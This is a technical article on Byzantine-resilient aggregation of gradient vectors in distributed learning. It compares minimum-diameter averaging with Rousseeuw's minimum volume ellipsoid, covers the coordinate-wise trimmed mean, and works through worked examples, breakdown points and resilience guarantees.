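# Minimum volume ellipsoid and coordinate-wise trimmed mean for Byzantine-resilient aggregation of vectors

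## Averaging vectors when some senders may lie

Byzantine-resilient aggregation means combining vectors from many computers into one when some of the computers may send wrong or hostile values. It comes up mainly in distributed machine learning, where many machines train one model together and merge their results in every round. They usually do this by taking a plain average, which a single bad machine can ruin. Minimum-diameter averaging and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean are two alternatives. Both build on ideas from robust statistics and have proofs that hold even when no machine can trust any other.

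A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, and training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. When the data sits on many machines, one round of gradient descent goes like this:

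1. Each machine draws a random batch of its own data and computes the gradient on that batch.
2. The machines send their gradients to a central server, or to one another.
3. Whoever receives the gradients combines them into one vector, normally their average.
4. The receiver subtracts a small multiple of that vector from the current parameters, and the next round begins from the result.

In symbols, $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$, where $x_t$ is the parameter vector in round $t$, $V_i$ is the vector from machine $i$, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $F$ is the aggregation rule, the function that turns the received vectors into one. In some newer schemes, the machines send something other than their latest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) analyses one in which each machine sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. The problem of choosing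 $F$ is the same in these schemes.

### One vector is enough to move a mean

Suppose three machines send vectors to a server to train a model with only two parameters. Two machines are honest and send $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 3)$, whose average is $(3, 2)$. The third machine's owner wants the server to use the opposite vector, $(-3, -2)$, which would increase the loss. The third machine sends $(-15, -10)$, so the three vectors add up to $(-9, -6)$ and their mean is $(-3, -2)$. The owner can make the mean equal any vector $U$ by sending $3U - (6, 4)$.

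Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version, which covers every linear combination of the vectors. Let $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with any non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. If machine $n$ sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

the honest terms cancel and the output is $U$. So no choice of non-zero weights tolerates even a single bad machine. A weight of zero on that machine would solve the problem, but to set it the server would have to know which machine is bad.

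Adding honest machines doesn't help much either. If 99 honest machines have average $g$, one liar can still turn the overall mean into $-g$ by sending $-199g$, compared with $-5g$ in the example with three machines. The survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a vector that long is easy to notice. A server could discard any vector above some length, which would stop the crudest attack. But if 20 machines out of 100 collude and each sends a vector just under the cutoff, they can still add to the mean a vector almost a fifth as long as the cutoff, in any direction they choose.

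A more promising approach than linear rules is to pick the received vector whose squared distances to all the others have the smallest sum. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one liar but not two. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose five honest machines send values very near 0, one liar sends 600, and a second liar sends 100, which is the mean of all seven values. The squared distances from 100 add up to about 300,000, and those from an honest value to about 370,000, so the rule picks 100. The first liar's value won't be selected, but it moves the mean to the second liar's value. A sound rule therefore has to prevent remote vectors from influencing the choice at all.

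### What a Byzantine node can do

A *Byzantine node* is a participant that may send anything, including different vectors to different receivers, and that may collude with other Byzantine nodes. The name comes from the "Byzantine generals" problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. The definition doesn't require malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the work by Blanchard and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biases in local datasets among the causes, along with attackers who try to compromise the whole system.

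There are $n$ nodes, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine. Proofs normally take the worst case, in which exactly $f$ are Byzantine and the other $h = n - f$ are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. In each round, a node waits for $q$ messages before it computes anything. The designer has to assume a value for $f$ in advance. Honest nodes know this value but don't know which nodes are Byzantine.

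The other quantity that matters throughout is the *diameter* $\Delta$, the largest Euclidean distance between two vectors of a set. Unless the text names another set, the set is that of the honest vectors:

$$\Delta = \max_{j,k \text{ honest}} \| x^{(j)} - x^{(k)} \|_2 .$$

In the example with three machines, $\Delta$ is the distance between $(2,1)$ and $(4,3)$, about 2.83. The liar's vector doesn't affect $\Delta$, however far away it is.

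*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) describes the adversary as "omniscient but not omnipotent". A single adversary controls all $f$ Byzantine nodes. It knows the learning objective, the algorithm and the data, and it can base its messages on any information in the system, including the honest vectors. It can also delay messages between honest nodes, but not forever. It cannot alter or forge honest nodes' messages, because receivers can authenticate the source. Authentication also prevents Sybil attacks, in which one attacker invents many fake participants to push the number of Byzantine nodes above $f$.

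A real attacker would rarely see every honest gradient before choosing its own, but a guarantee against one that does also holds against any weaker attacker and against plain malfunction. *ProDiGy* (2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) both still assume that attackers have full knowledge and can collude.

### With a trusted server and without one

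In the first of the two settings, all nodes send their vectors to one server that reliably follows the protocol. The server computes $F$ once and sends everyone the same new parameters. A Byzantine node can lie about its gradient, but only the server receives the lie, so all honest nodes still have the same parameters. Blanchard and colleagues work in this setting and remark that classical replication techniques could keep the server from being a single point of failure.

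In the serverless setting, every node sends its vector to every other node, and each node applies $F$ to what it receives. (This assumes a link between every pair of nodes. *Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with missing links, which need extra conditions on the shape of the network.) The nodes don't have to rely on a privileged node, but a Byzantine node can now send different vectors to different nodes. In the example, the third machine could send $(-15, -10)$ to the first machine and a harmless $(3, 2)$ to the second. If both take plain means, the first gets $(-3, -2)$ and the second gets $(3, 2)$, so their models move in opposite directions.

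This kind of drift does lasting damage because each node computes its gradient at its own parameters. Once two honest nodes hold very different parameters, the gradient of one may be irrelevant to the other, particularly for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. A serverless method must therefore stay near the honest average and keep pulling the honest nodes back together. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues do this by running their aggregation procedure twice per iteration, first on the gradients and then on the updated parameters. The second run is unnecessary with a trusted server.

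Most of the early literature assumed a central server. In *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues observed that all existing proposals for tolerating Byzantine workers required trusting that server. A rule that works on a server may not work without one, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that the server-based methods can achieve full resilience without a coordinator.

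### Why a node may have to proceed with n − f messages

The second distinction concerns timing. In a *synchronous* network, every message arrives within a known delay, so a round can end at a fixed time, and a node whose message is missing by then must be faulty. In Blanchard and colleagues' setup, the server replaces the missing vector with the zero vector, so the rule always works with $q = n$ vectors.

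An *asynchronous* network has no bound on message delay. In the formal version that *Aleph* (2019) adopts, the adversary controls all delays but must eventually deliver every message. Nodes proceed at different speeds, so they label each message with its round number to avoid mixing an old vector into a new round.

Suppose that $n = 10$ and $f = 2$, and that a node has received 8 vectors. The two missing senders may be honest but slow, or they may be Byzantine and never send anything, in which case a node that waits for a ninth vector will wait forever. The node cannot tell these cases apart, so *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (2026) draws the standard conclusion that a node can wait for at most $n - f$ messages in a round, or $q \le h$ in the notation above.

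If the two missing senders were honest, both Byzantine vectors are among the 8 that arrived, so only $n - 2f = 6$ of those 8 are honest. The share of Byzantine vectors then rises from 20% to 25%. The adversary controls the delays, so it also picks which honest vectors go missing, and it can pick different ones for different receivers. Two honest nodes can therefore get different outputs even if every Byzantine node sends the same vector to everybody.

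A trusted server prevents conflicting messages, but over an asynchronous network it must still either proceed without some honest vectors or risk waiting forever.

Asynchrony also limits how closely serverless nodes can agree. On an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement if even one node may crash, let alone lie. *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (2024) restates the known result that approximate agreement is still possible, so serverless methods are designed to produce nearly equal vectors.

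### The two rules and their target

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) finds the group of $q - f$ received vectors with the smallest diameter and returns the group's average. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean (CWTM) drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

On the three vectors $(2,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(-15,-10)$, with $f = 1$, MDA keeps the two honest vectors and returns $(3, 2)$. CWTM keeps the middle value of each coordinate and returns $(2, 1)$. That is about 1.41 away from the honest average, or half of $\Delta$, and a long way from the attacker's target. (This is no evidence that MDA is the better rule, since an attacker who knew which rule it faced would send something else.)

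Both rules estimate the average of the honest vectors. Without faults, training minimises the average of all the nodes' losses, whose gradient is the average of their gradients. Byzantine nodes may have no real data, so the sensible objective is the average loss over the honest nodes, whose gradient is the average of the honest gradients. Averaging also reduces noise. If $h$ honest nodes send independent estimates of the same gradient, each with variance $\sigma^2$, their mean has variance $\sigma^2/h$. Some authors require only a point in the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. Any single honest vector meets that requirement, but returning one would waste the work of most of the machines.

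No rule can always hit the honest average, however, and the size of the unavoidable miss depends on how much the honest nodes disagree. Go back to $n = 10$ and $f = 2$, with a trusted server and a synchronous network, and let the server receive eight 0s and two 1s. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The two 1s are lies. All honest nodes sent 0, so the honest average is 0 and $\Delta = 0$.
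- The two 1s are honest, and two of the 0s are lies. The honest nodes sent six 0s and two 1s, so the honest average is 0.25 and $\Delta = 1$.

The input is the same under both explanations, so the output must be the same. A rule that guarantees an error of at most some fixed multiple of $\Delta$ has to return exactly 0, because $\Delta$ is 0 under the first explanation. If the second explanation is true, the rule is then off by 0.25, which is $f/h$ times $\Delta$. Returning a value between 0 and 0.25 would be wrong under both explanations.

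El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues state this $f/h$ limit for synchronous algorithms and prove that it rises to $2f/h$ for asynchronous ones with $q = h$. Their construction, with the same numbers, has four honest nodes at 0 and four at 1. The two Byzantine nodes also send 0, while the adversary delays two of the 1s. A node then receives six 0s and two 1s. It would receive the same values if all honest nodes held 0 and the two Byzantine nodes sent 1, so it has to return 0, even though the honest average here is 0.5.

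According to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), the largest deviation among the honest messages sets an upper bound on the error of most leading robust rules. These rules therefore have a tighter error guarantee when the honest messages are closer together.

Part of that spread is sampling noise, which larger batches reduce, since a batch of $b$ examples divides the standard deviation of a gradient estimate by $\sqrt{b}$. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues increase the batch size during training because the true gradient shrinks near a minimum, and the same amount of noise then lets an attacker distort the estimate more relative to the gradient. The rest of the spread comes from heterogeneous data, whose distribution differs from node to node, and larger batches do not reduce it.

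## The minimum volume ellipsoid and its replacement by the diameter

Minimum-diameter averaging adapts an older idea from statistics. In the mid-1980s, Peter Rousseeuw proposed estimating the location of a cloud of points from its most compact part, measuring compactness by the volume of an ellipsoid around the points. Volume is useless when there are fewer points than coordinates, as is usual in training, so minimum-diameter averaging uses the diameter, the largest distance between two points. The two measures can select different vectors from the same set, so the change affects the result as well as the amount of computation.

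### How the estimator works

In one dimension, the estimator finds the shortest interval that contains $m$ of the $q$ values and returns its midpoint. For the values 1, 4, 5, 6, 8, 20 and 21, with $m = 4$, the shortest interval runs from 4 to 8, so the estimate is 6. The mean is about 9.3 because 20 and 21 raise it.

Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, replaced the interval with an ellipsoid to cover several dimensions. He gave the definition there in one sentence and pointed to a chapter then in press, *Multivariate Estimation with High Breakdown Point* (1985), which the machine-learning papers cite. An ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions has a centre $\mu$ and a shape matrix $S$, and it contains the points $x$ for which $(x-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu) \le 1$. Its volume is a constant times $\sqrt{\det S}$. The *minimum volume ellipsoid* (MVE) estimator solves

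$$\min_{\mu,\,S}\ \det S \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\{\, i : (x_i-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x_i-\mu) \le 1 \,\} \ge m ,$$

where $\mu$ is any point and $S$ any symmetric positive definite matrix. In other words, it fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around each subset of $m$ points, keeps the smallest of these ellipsoids, and returns its centre. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, in *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*, a review of the method, put a constant $c^2$ in place of the 1, so that $S$ also estimates the covariance matrix of normally distributed data. The constant doesn't affect $\mu$.

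The user chooses $m$, anywhere from just over half of the points to all of them. A server that expects at most $f$ Byzantine vectors among $q$ would naturally set $m = q - f$.

Statisticians originally used the MVE to find outliers in tables with many rows and few columns. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw give the example of 62 samples of pulp fibre with four measured properties. When they measured each sample's distance from the ordinary mean, scaled by the ordinary covariance matrix, at most two samples looked slightly unusual. Distances based on the MVE showed two far outliers and seven milder ones. The outliers had stretched the ordinary covariance matrix so much that their own distances looked small, which statisticians call masking.

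### Breakdown point and affine equivariance

The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of the points that an attacker has to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw stresses that the definition involves no probability distributions. It therefore suits Byzantine nodes, whose vectors need not follow any distribution. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/q$, since replacing one point is enough.

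For the MVE, Van Aelst and Rousseeuw give

$$\frac{\min(q-m+1,\; m-d)}{q},$$

provided that the original points are in *general position*, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane. (A hyperplane is a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space, such as a line in the plane.) The two terms correspond to two attacks:

- If the attacker replaces $q-m+1$ points, only $m-1$ original ones remain. Every ellipsoid that covers $m$ points then has to reach a replaced point, however far away it is.
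- The attacker can also put $m-d$ points on a hyperplane through $d$ of the original points. That makes $m$ points on one hyperplane, and an ellipsoid around them can be arbitrarily thin. Its volume can therefore be as close to zero as one likes even if the attacker's points are extremely far away.

With 20 points in the plane and $m = 11$, the first attack requires ten points and the second requires nine, so the breakdown point is 45%. The best choice of $m$ is $(q+d+1)/2$, rounded down, which makes the breakdown point approach 50% as the number of points grows. If the ellipsoid must contain all the points, so that $m = q$, the breakdown point drops to $1/q$, the same as for the mean.

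The MVE is also *affine equivariant*, which means that shifting, rotating, stretching or shearing all the points transforms the estimate in the same way. Replacing each $x_i$ with $Ax_i + b$, for an invertible matrix $A$, changes $\mu$ to $A\mu + b$, because the transformation multiplies the volume of every ellipsoid by $|\det A|$ and so the smallest one remains the smallest. It therefore doesn't matter whether a coordinate is in metres or millimetres. Davies (1992), in *The Asymptotics of Rousseeuw's Minimum Volume Ellipsoid Estimator*, notes that no affine equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point.

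The centre of the minimum volume ellipsoid is a noisier estimate than the mean. Davies proved that it converges at the rate $q^{-1/3}$, while the mean of independent points converges at $q^{-1/2}$. With a thousand times as many points, its typical error shrinks by a factor of 10 instead of about 32. Once the subset is fixed, the centre depends only on the points on the ellipsoid's surface, so most of the honest machines' work would contribute nothing to the output.

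After computing the MVE, statisticians usually discard the points that lie too far from its centre, relative to its shape, and average the others. In *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991) showed that this step preserves the breakdown point. According to Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, it makes the estimate much more precise on samples of realistic size but doesn't improve the convergence rate.

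Minimum-diameter averaging also returns an average of the points it keeps. In one dimension, length and diameter are the same, so it selects the same group as the MVE but returns the mean instead of the midpoint. In the example with seven values, this gives 5.75 instead of 6. Statisticians already knew this estimator from a 1972 Princeton study as the "shorth", the mean of the shortest half of the data. Rousseeuw notes that the shorth also converges at the slow rate, so averaging the kept points doesn't fully solve the problem of noise.

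### Three estimators that are easy to confuse with it

Many texts outside robust statistics use "minimum volume ellipsoid" for the smallest ellipsoid that contains every point. This is the case $m = q$, and it offers no protection. Suppose honest points lie close to the segment from $(-4,0)$ to $(4,0)$ and a liar sends $(0, Y)$ for some large $Y$. The smallest ellipse around all the points is centred at $(0, Y/3)$, so the liar can move the centre as far as it likes.

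Rousseeuw introduced the *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD) alongside the MVE. It finds the $m$ points whose sample covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and returns their mean. The covariance matrix depends on all $m$ points, while the smallest ellipsoid depends only on the outermost ones. The MCD has the same breakdown point as the MVE and converges at the usual rate of $q^{-1/2}$. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw report that many users have preferred it since 1999, when a much faster algorithm for it appeared.

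*The smallest ball.* Rousseeuw also considered the centre of the smallest ball that covers half of the points. Its breakdown point is 50%, but it is equivariant only under shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Stretching a single coordinate can change which points the ball covers. The diameter has the same limitation, since it too depends only on ordinary distances. (The smallest *enclosing* ball has to cover all the points, and a single far point can drag its centre away.)

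### Computing it

An exact search has to consider every subset of $m$ points. For the 62 pulp samples, with the standard choice of $m = 33$, there are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ subsets. Software therefore uses an approximation, which Van Aelst and Rousseeuw describe as follows:

1. Draw $d+1$ points at random, and compute their mean and covariance matrix, which define an ellipsoid.
2. If the covariance matrix is singular, meaning that the points lie on one hyperplane, add points until it no longer is.
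3. Inflate or shrink the ellipsoid until it covers exactly $m$ points, and record its volume.
4. Repeat with new draws, and return the smallest ellipsoid found.

Standard programs make 3,000 draws. For 677 metal parts with nine measurements each, an ordinary computer made 30,000 draws in under nine seconds. Even those 30,000 are a tiny sample of the roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible draws.

Each draw needs at least $d + 1$ points. That is ten parts when each part has nine measurements, but a million and one gradients for a model with a million parameters.

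### Why volume fails for large models

With $d$ or fewer points in $d$ dimensions, no minimum volume ellipsoid exists, so more computing power would not help. Such points always lie on a hyperplane, just as two points in the plane lie on a line and three points in space lie on a plane. An ellipsoid around them can be as thin as one likes in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, so its volume can be arbitrarily close to zero. It cannot equal zero, because a positive definite $S$ cannot have determinant zero.

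If a server keeps $q - f$ vectors and $q - f \le d$, the minimum ellipsoid of every candidate subset has zero volume, so the rule has no basis for choosing between them. In the earlier example with vectors $(2,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(-15,-10)$ and $f = 1$, the server has to keep two vectors, and every pair lies on a line with zero area. The diameter still separates the honest pair from the two pairs that contain the liar's vector, which both have a diameter above 20.

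Escaping the tie isn't sufficient either. With $m = q - f$, the breakdown formula allows for $f$ bad points only if $q - f - d \ge f + 1$, which means

$$q \ge 2f + d + 1 .$$

For a million parameters and two Byzantine nodes, the server would need at least 1,000,005 vectors. Training runs usually have far fewer machines than parameters.

The size of the shape matrix is another obstacle. The matrix is symmetric, so storing it takes $d(d+1)/2$ numbers. For a million parameters that is about 500 billion numbers, or 2 terabytes at four bytes each, while one gradient takes 4 megabytes. A rule based on distances needs only one number per pair of vectors, or 4,950 for 100 machines.

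One could try to rescue the volume by measuring it only inside the subspace that the points span. A group of $m$ points normally spans $m-1$ dimensions and has a positive volume there, just as three points in space form a triangle with a positive area. This would avoid both the tie and the huge matrix, but it would let a single liar defeat the rule. Suppose that the liar knows two honest vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ and sends

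$$x_1 + 1000\,(x_2 - x_1),$$

a point far out on the line through them. Any group that contains these three vectors spans at most $m-2$ dimensions, so its volume in $m-1$ dimensions is zero. If the honest vectors are in general position among themselves, the all-honest group has a positive volume and loses. The liar can replace 1000 with any larger number.

Statisticians face the same shortage of points in other fields, such as genetics, where a table can have many more columns than rows. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw listed robust estimation with few points in very high dimensions as a challenge for future research. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, cover a regularised MCD for data with more dimensions than cases. This method mixes a fixed positive definite matrix into the covariance matrix so the determinant is never zero. The groups no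 longer tie, but the selection depends partly on the matrix the user mixes in.

### How the diameter rule got its names

The learning literature used the diameter from the start, although the names sometimes suggest otherwise. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, called the rule "Brute", after its brute-force search through the subsets. It averages the $n - f$ "most clumped" gradients, and they describe it only as "reminiscent of" Rousseeuw's ellipsoid. In symbols, with $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of received gradients, the rule selects

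$$\mathcal{S} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{Q} \subset \mathcal{X},\ |\mathcal{Q}| = n-f}\ \ \max_{g_i,\, g_j \in \mathcal{Q}} \| g_i - g_j \|$$

and returns the average of the gradients in $\mathcal{S}$. The formula contains no ellipsoid, volume or shape matrix.

The name "minimum-diameter averaging" was in use by November 2019. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) use the rule under that name in LiuBei, a training system in which neither the workers nor the servers are trusted. They credit the proof of its Byzantine resilience to the 2018 paper but write that Rousseeuw introduced the function in 1985. This gives Rousseeuw too much credit, because both his 1984 paper and his later review with Van Aelst describe the 1985 estimator as the centre of an ellipsoid.

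The older name then came back for a time. In the August 2020 abstract of their work on collaborative learning, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues referred to the minimum volume ellipsoid, and a reader of the abstract alone could conclude that nodes have to compute one. In the December 2020 text, they referred to a "variant" of it. In the 2021 version, they called the rule minimum-diameter averaging, wrote that it "uses the same principle" as Rousseeuw's estimator, and credited the 2018 paper with bringing it into machine learning. This last description is the most accurate, because both methods search for the most compact subset of a given size but differ in how they measure compactness and in what they output.

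### An example where the two rules disagree

Suppose that five honest nodes send nearly collinear vectors in the plane:

$$(-4,\,0),\quad (-2,\,0.1),\quad (0,\,-0.1),\quad (2,\,0.1),\quad (4,\,0).$$

A Byzantine node sends $(0, 3)$. With $f = 1$, the server keeps five of the six vectors. The honest average is $(0, 0.02)$ and the honest diameter $\Delta$ is 8.

The ellipsoid rule keeps the honest five. An ellipse centred at the origin with a half-width of 4 and a half-height of about 0.116 covers all of them, and its area is $\pi \times 4 \times 0.116 \approx 1.45$. (The smallest ellipse that covers them has an area of about 1.35.) Any other group of five contains $(0,3)$ and at least one of the two end points, so an ellipse around it contains a triangle with an area of at least 8.8, such as the one with corners $(-4,0)$, $(2,0.1)$ and $(0,3)$. The smallest ellipse around a triangle has about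 2.4 times the triangle's area, so the ellipse around any such group has an area larger than 21.

The diameter rule drops an honest end point and keeps the Byzantine vector. Without $(4,0)$, the largest remaining distance is between $(-4,0)$ and $(2,0.1)$, about 6.0. The Byzantine vector is only 5 away from $(-4,0)$, so it doesn't increase the diameter at all. The honest five have a diameter of 8 and lose. (Dropping $(-4,0)$ instead gives an equally small diameter, with a mirror-image result.)

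The related estimators give these results on the same six points:

| Rule | What it minimises | Keeps $(0,3)$? | Output | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVE, five points | area of the ellipse | no | $(0,\ 0.007)$ | 0.01 |
| MCD, five points | determinant of the covariance matrix | no | $(0,\ 0.02)$ | 0 |
| Smallest ball, five points | radius | yes | $(-1.00,\ 0.17)$ | 1.01 |
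| Minimum-diameter averaging | largest distance | yes | $(-0.8,\ 0.62)$ | 1.00 |
| Ellipse around all six | area of the ellipse | yes | $(0,\ 1)$ | 0.98 |

The two rules that account for the cloud's shape reject the liar. The honest points vary a lot from left to right and hardly at all up and down, so a point 3 units above them is an obvious outlier relative to that shape. The diameter rule uses ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike, and 3 units is short in a cloud 8 units long. Even so, it misses the honest average by only 1.00, an eighth of $\Delta$.

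Sensitivity to shape can also do much more damage than that. Now let the honest vectors be

$$(-4,\,0),\quad (-2,\,0),\quad (2,\,0),\quad (4,\,0),\quad (0,\,-0.1),$$

and let the Byzantine node send $(1000, 0)$. The honest five have a positive area because one of them lies below the axis. The other four and the Byzantine vector all lie on the axis, so an ellipse around these five can have an area as close to zero as one likes. The ellipsoid rule prefers this group, and the midpoint of the segment that it covers is $(498, 0)$.

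Four of the honest points in this example lie on a line, so they are not in general position. But the breakdown guarantee would hardly help even if they were. If we move $(-2,0)$ up by 0.0001 and $(2,0)$ down by 0.0001, no three honest points lie on a line. The estimator still chooses the flat group, whose ellipse has an area of at most 0.32, compared with at least 0.4 for the honest five. The centre is still more than 300 units away from the honest vectors, which are at most 8 apart. The estimator hasn't technically broken down, because it would no longer choose the flat group if the liar moved far enough away. But the breakdown point only guarantees that the error is finite, and flattening the honest points further can make the error an arbitrarily large multiple of $\Delta$. Rousseeuw warned that a high breakdown point is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

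The diameter rule keeps the five honest vectors in both versions because their diameter is 8, while any group that contains $(1000,0)$ has a diameter of at least 1,002.

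## What a resilient aggregate must guarantee

In the examples so far, we measured a rule's error as a fraction of the honest diameter $\Delta$. A guarantee has to limit that fraction for every input and every attack. With a trusted server, the guarantee only needs to limit the error of a single output. Nodes without a server must also end up close to one another, so their guarantee has two parts.

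Most of the numerical examples below have one Byzantine node and 100 honest ones, so $f = 1$, $h = 100$ and $n = 101$.

### The guarantee with a trusted server

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, call $F$ an *$(f, \lambda)$-resilient averaging* rule if every collection of $n$ vectors and every set $S$ of $n - f$ of them satisfy

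$$\| F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \| \le \lambda \max_{i,j \in S} \| x_i - x_j \| ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the vectors in $S$. The number $\lambda$ is the *resilience coefficient*, and smaller is better.

The server doesn't know which vectors are honest, so the inequality must hold for every group of $n - f$ vectors that could be the honest group. The closer together the vectors in a group are, the closer the output must be to their average. If they are identical, the output must equal that vector. If the 100 honest gradients are at most 5 apart and $\lambda = 0.02$, the output is within 0.1 of their average, whatever the 101st node sends.

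The definition concerns a single use of the rule, so one can prove that a rule satisfies it without analysing the training process. A convergence proof can then use $\lambda$ without the details of how the rule works. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) likewise notes that Byzantine-resilient training methods work with many aggregation rules that meet suitable error conditions. Minimum-diameter averaging and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean both satisfy the definition for any $f < n/2$, with different values of $\lambda$.

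The coefficient also affects how long training takes. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that all honest nodes draw from the same data distribution, that their gradients have noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$, and that they send momentums instead of raw gradients. After $T$ steps, the expected squared norm of the true gradient is then at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{h} + \lambda^2 h\right)} .$$

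The term $1/h$ comes from averaging over the honest nodes, and $\lambda^2 h$ is the price of the attack. With 100 honest nodes, the bracket is 0.02 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 100 for $\lambda = 1$. To guarantee the same gradient norm, the rule with $\lambda = 1$ needs thousands of times as many steps. (These are upper bounds, so an actual run may go much better.)

No rule can have a $\lambda$ below $f/h$, as the earlier example with eight 0s and two 1s showed. With one Byzantine node and 100 honest ones, that minimum is 0.01.

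No $\lambda$ is large enough when half of the senders may be Byzantine. Suppose $n = 4$, $f = 2$, and the server receives 0, 0, 1 and 1. Either pair could be the honest group, and since each has zero diameter, the output would have to equal both 0 and 1. Replacing the ones with a million makes the gap a million times wider, but both groups still have zero diameter. The same conflict arises for any $f \ge n/2$, because $n$ vectors can then contain two disjoint groups of $n - f$ identical vectors. The server needs information beyond the vectors to determine which group is honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a server with its own verified data can tolerate even a Byzantine majority.

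Some later work measures the spread of the honest vectors by variance instead of diameter. A rule is *$(f, \kappa)$-robust* if its squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the vectors in $S$ from their mean. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) cites a lower limit of $\kappa \ge f/(n-2f)$, which grows without bound as $f$ approaches $n/2$, while the limit on $\lambda$ only rises towards 1.

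To see why they differ, let $n = 101$ and $f = 50$, and suppose the server receives 51 zeros and 50 ones. It has to return 0, since the zeros could be the honest vectors. But the honest vectors could also be the 50 ones and a single zero, whose average is about 0.98. The error is then slightly less than the diameter, but about seven times the standard deviation. One honest outlier can make the diameter large, so a guarantee in terms of $\Delta$ can seem strong even when the output is far from nearly all the honest vectors.

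### Averaging agreement

For nodes without a server, El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a problem called *averaging agreement*. Each honest node $j$ starts with a vector $x^{(j)}$ and ends with a vector $y^{(j)}$. The nodes also receive a whole number $N$ that sets how closely they have to agree. A deterministic protocol achieves *$C$-averaging agreement* if, for every $N$, every family of starting vectors and every attack,

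$$\Delta(y) \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \| \bar{y} - \bar{x} \| \le C \, \Delta(x) ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are averages over the honest nodes. In other words, the protocol halves the honest diameter $N$ times without moving the honest average by more than $C\Delta$. For randomised protocols, the same limits apply to the expected squares. The factor $C$ is the *averaging constant*, and it must not depend on $N$.

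Either condition is easy to meet alone. If every node outputs the zero vector, the nodes agree perfectly but may be far from the honest average. If every node keeps its own vector, the average is exactly right, but the nodes are no closer together.

Farhadkhani's (2022) talk on this work, *Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem*, gives an example with three honest nodes and one Byzantine node. The honest nodes start at $(0,1,3)$, $(2,3,3)$ and $(7,2,6)$, whose average is $(3,2,4)$, and end at $(2,2,3)$, $(2,3,3)$ and $(2,3,4)$. Their diameter falls from 7.68 to 1.41, enough for two halvings but not three. The average of the outputs is 1.37 away from the honest average, or 0.18 times the original diameter. The point $(2,2,3)$ lies outside the convex hull of the honest vectors. Averaging agreement allows this, so it doesn't need more nodes in higher dimensions, as the older requirement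 that outputs stay inside the hull does.

Protocols usually reach agreement over several rounds. In each round, the nodes exchange their current vectors, and each node applies an aggregation rule to what it receives. The honest average can move a little every time, but the total movement stays limited because the diameter keeps shrinking. If each round halves the diameter and moves the average by at most 0.02 times the current diameter, the total is at most

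$$0.02\,\Delta\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = 0.04\,\Delta ,$$

no matter how many rounds the nodes run.

The second condition constrains only the average of the outputs, but together the two conditions guarantee that every honest output is within $(C + 2^{-N})\Delta$ of the average of the honest nodes' starting vectors. With a trusted server there is only one output, so the first condition holds automatically and $C$ plays the same role as $\lambda$.

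### From agreement to learning

El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduced averaging agreement because it is equivalent to the learning problem they wanted to solve. In that problem, which they call *collaborative learning*, each honest node $j$ has its own data and its own loss $\mathcal{L}^{(j)}$. The nodes want to reach nearly equal parameters at which the average loss $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ has a small gradient. How small it can be depends on how much their data differs, which the constant $K$ measures:

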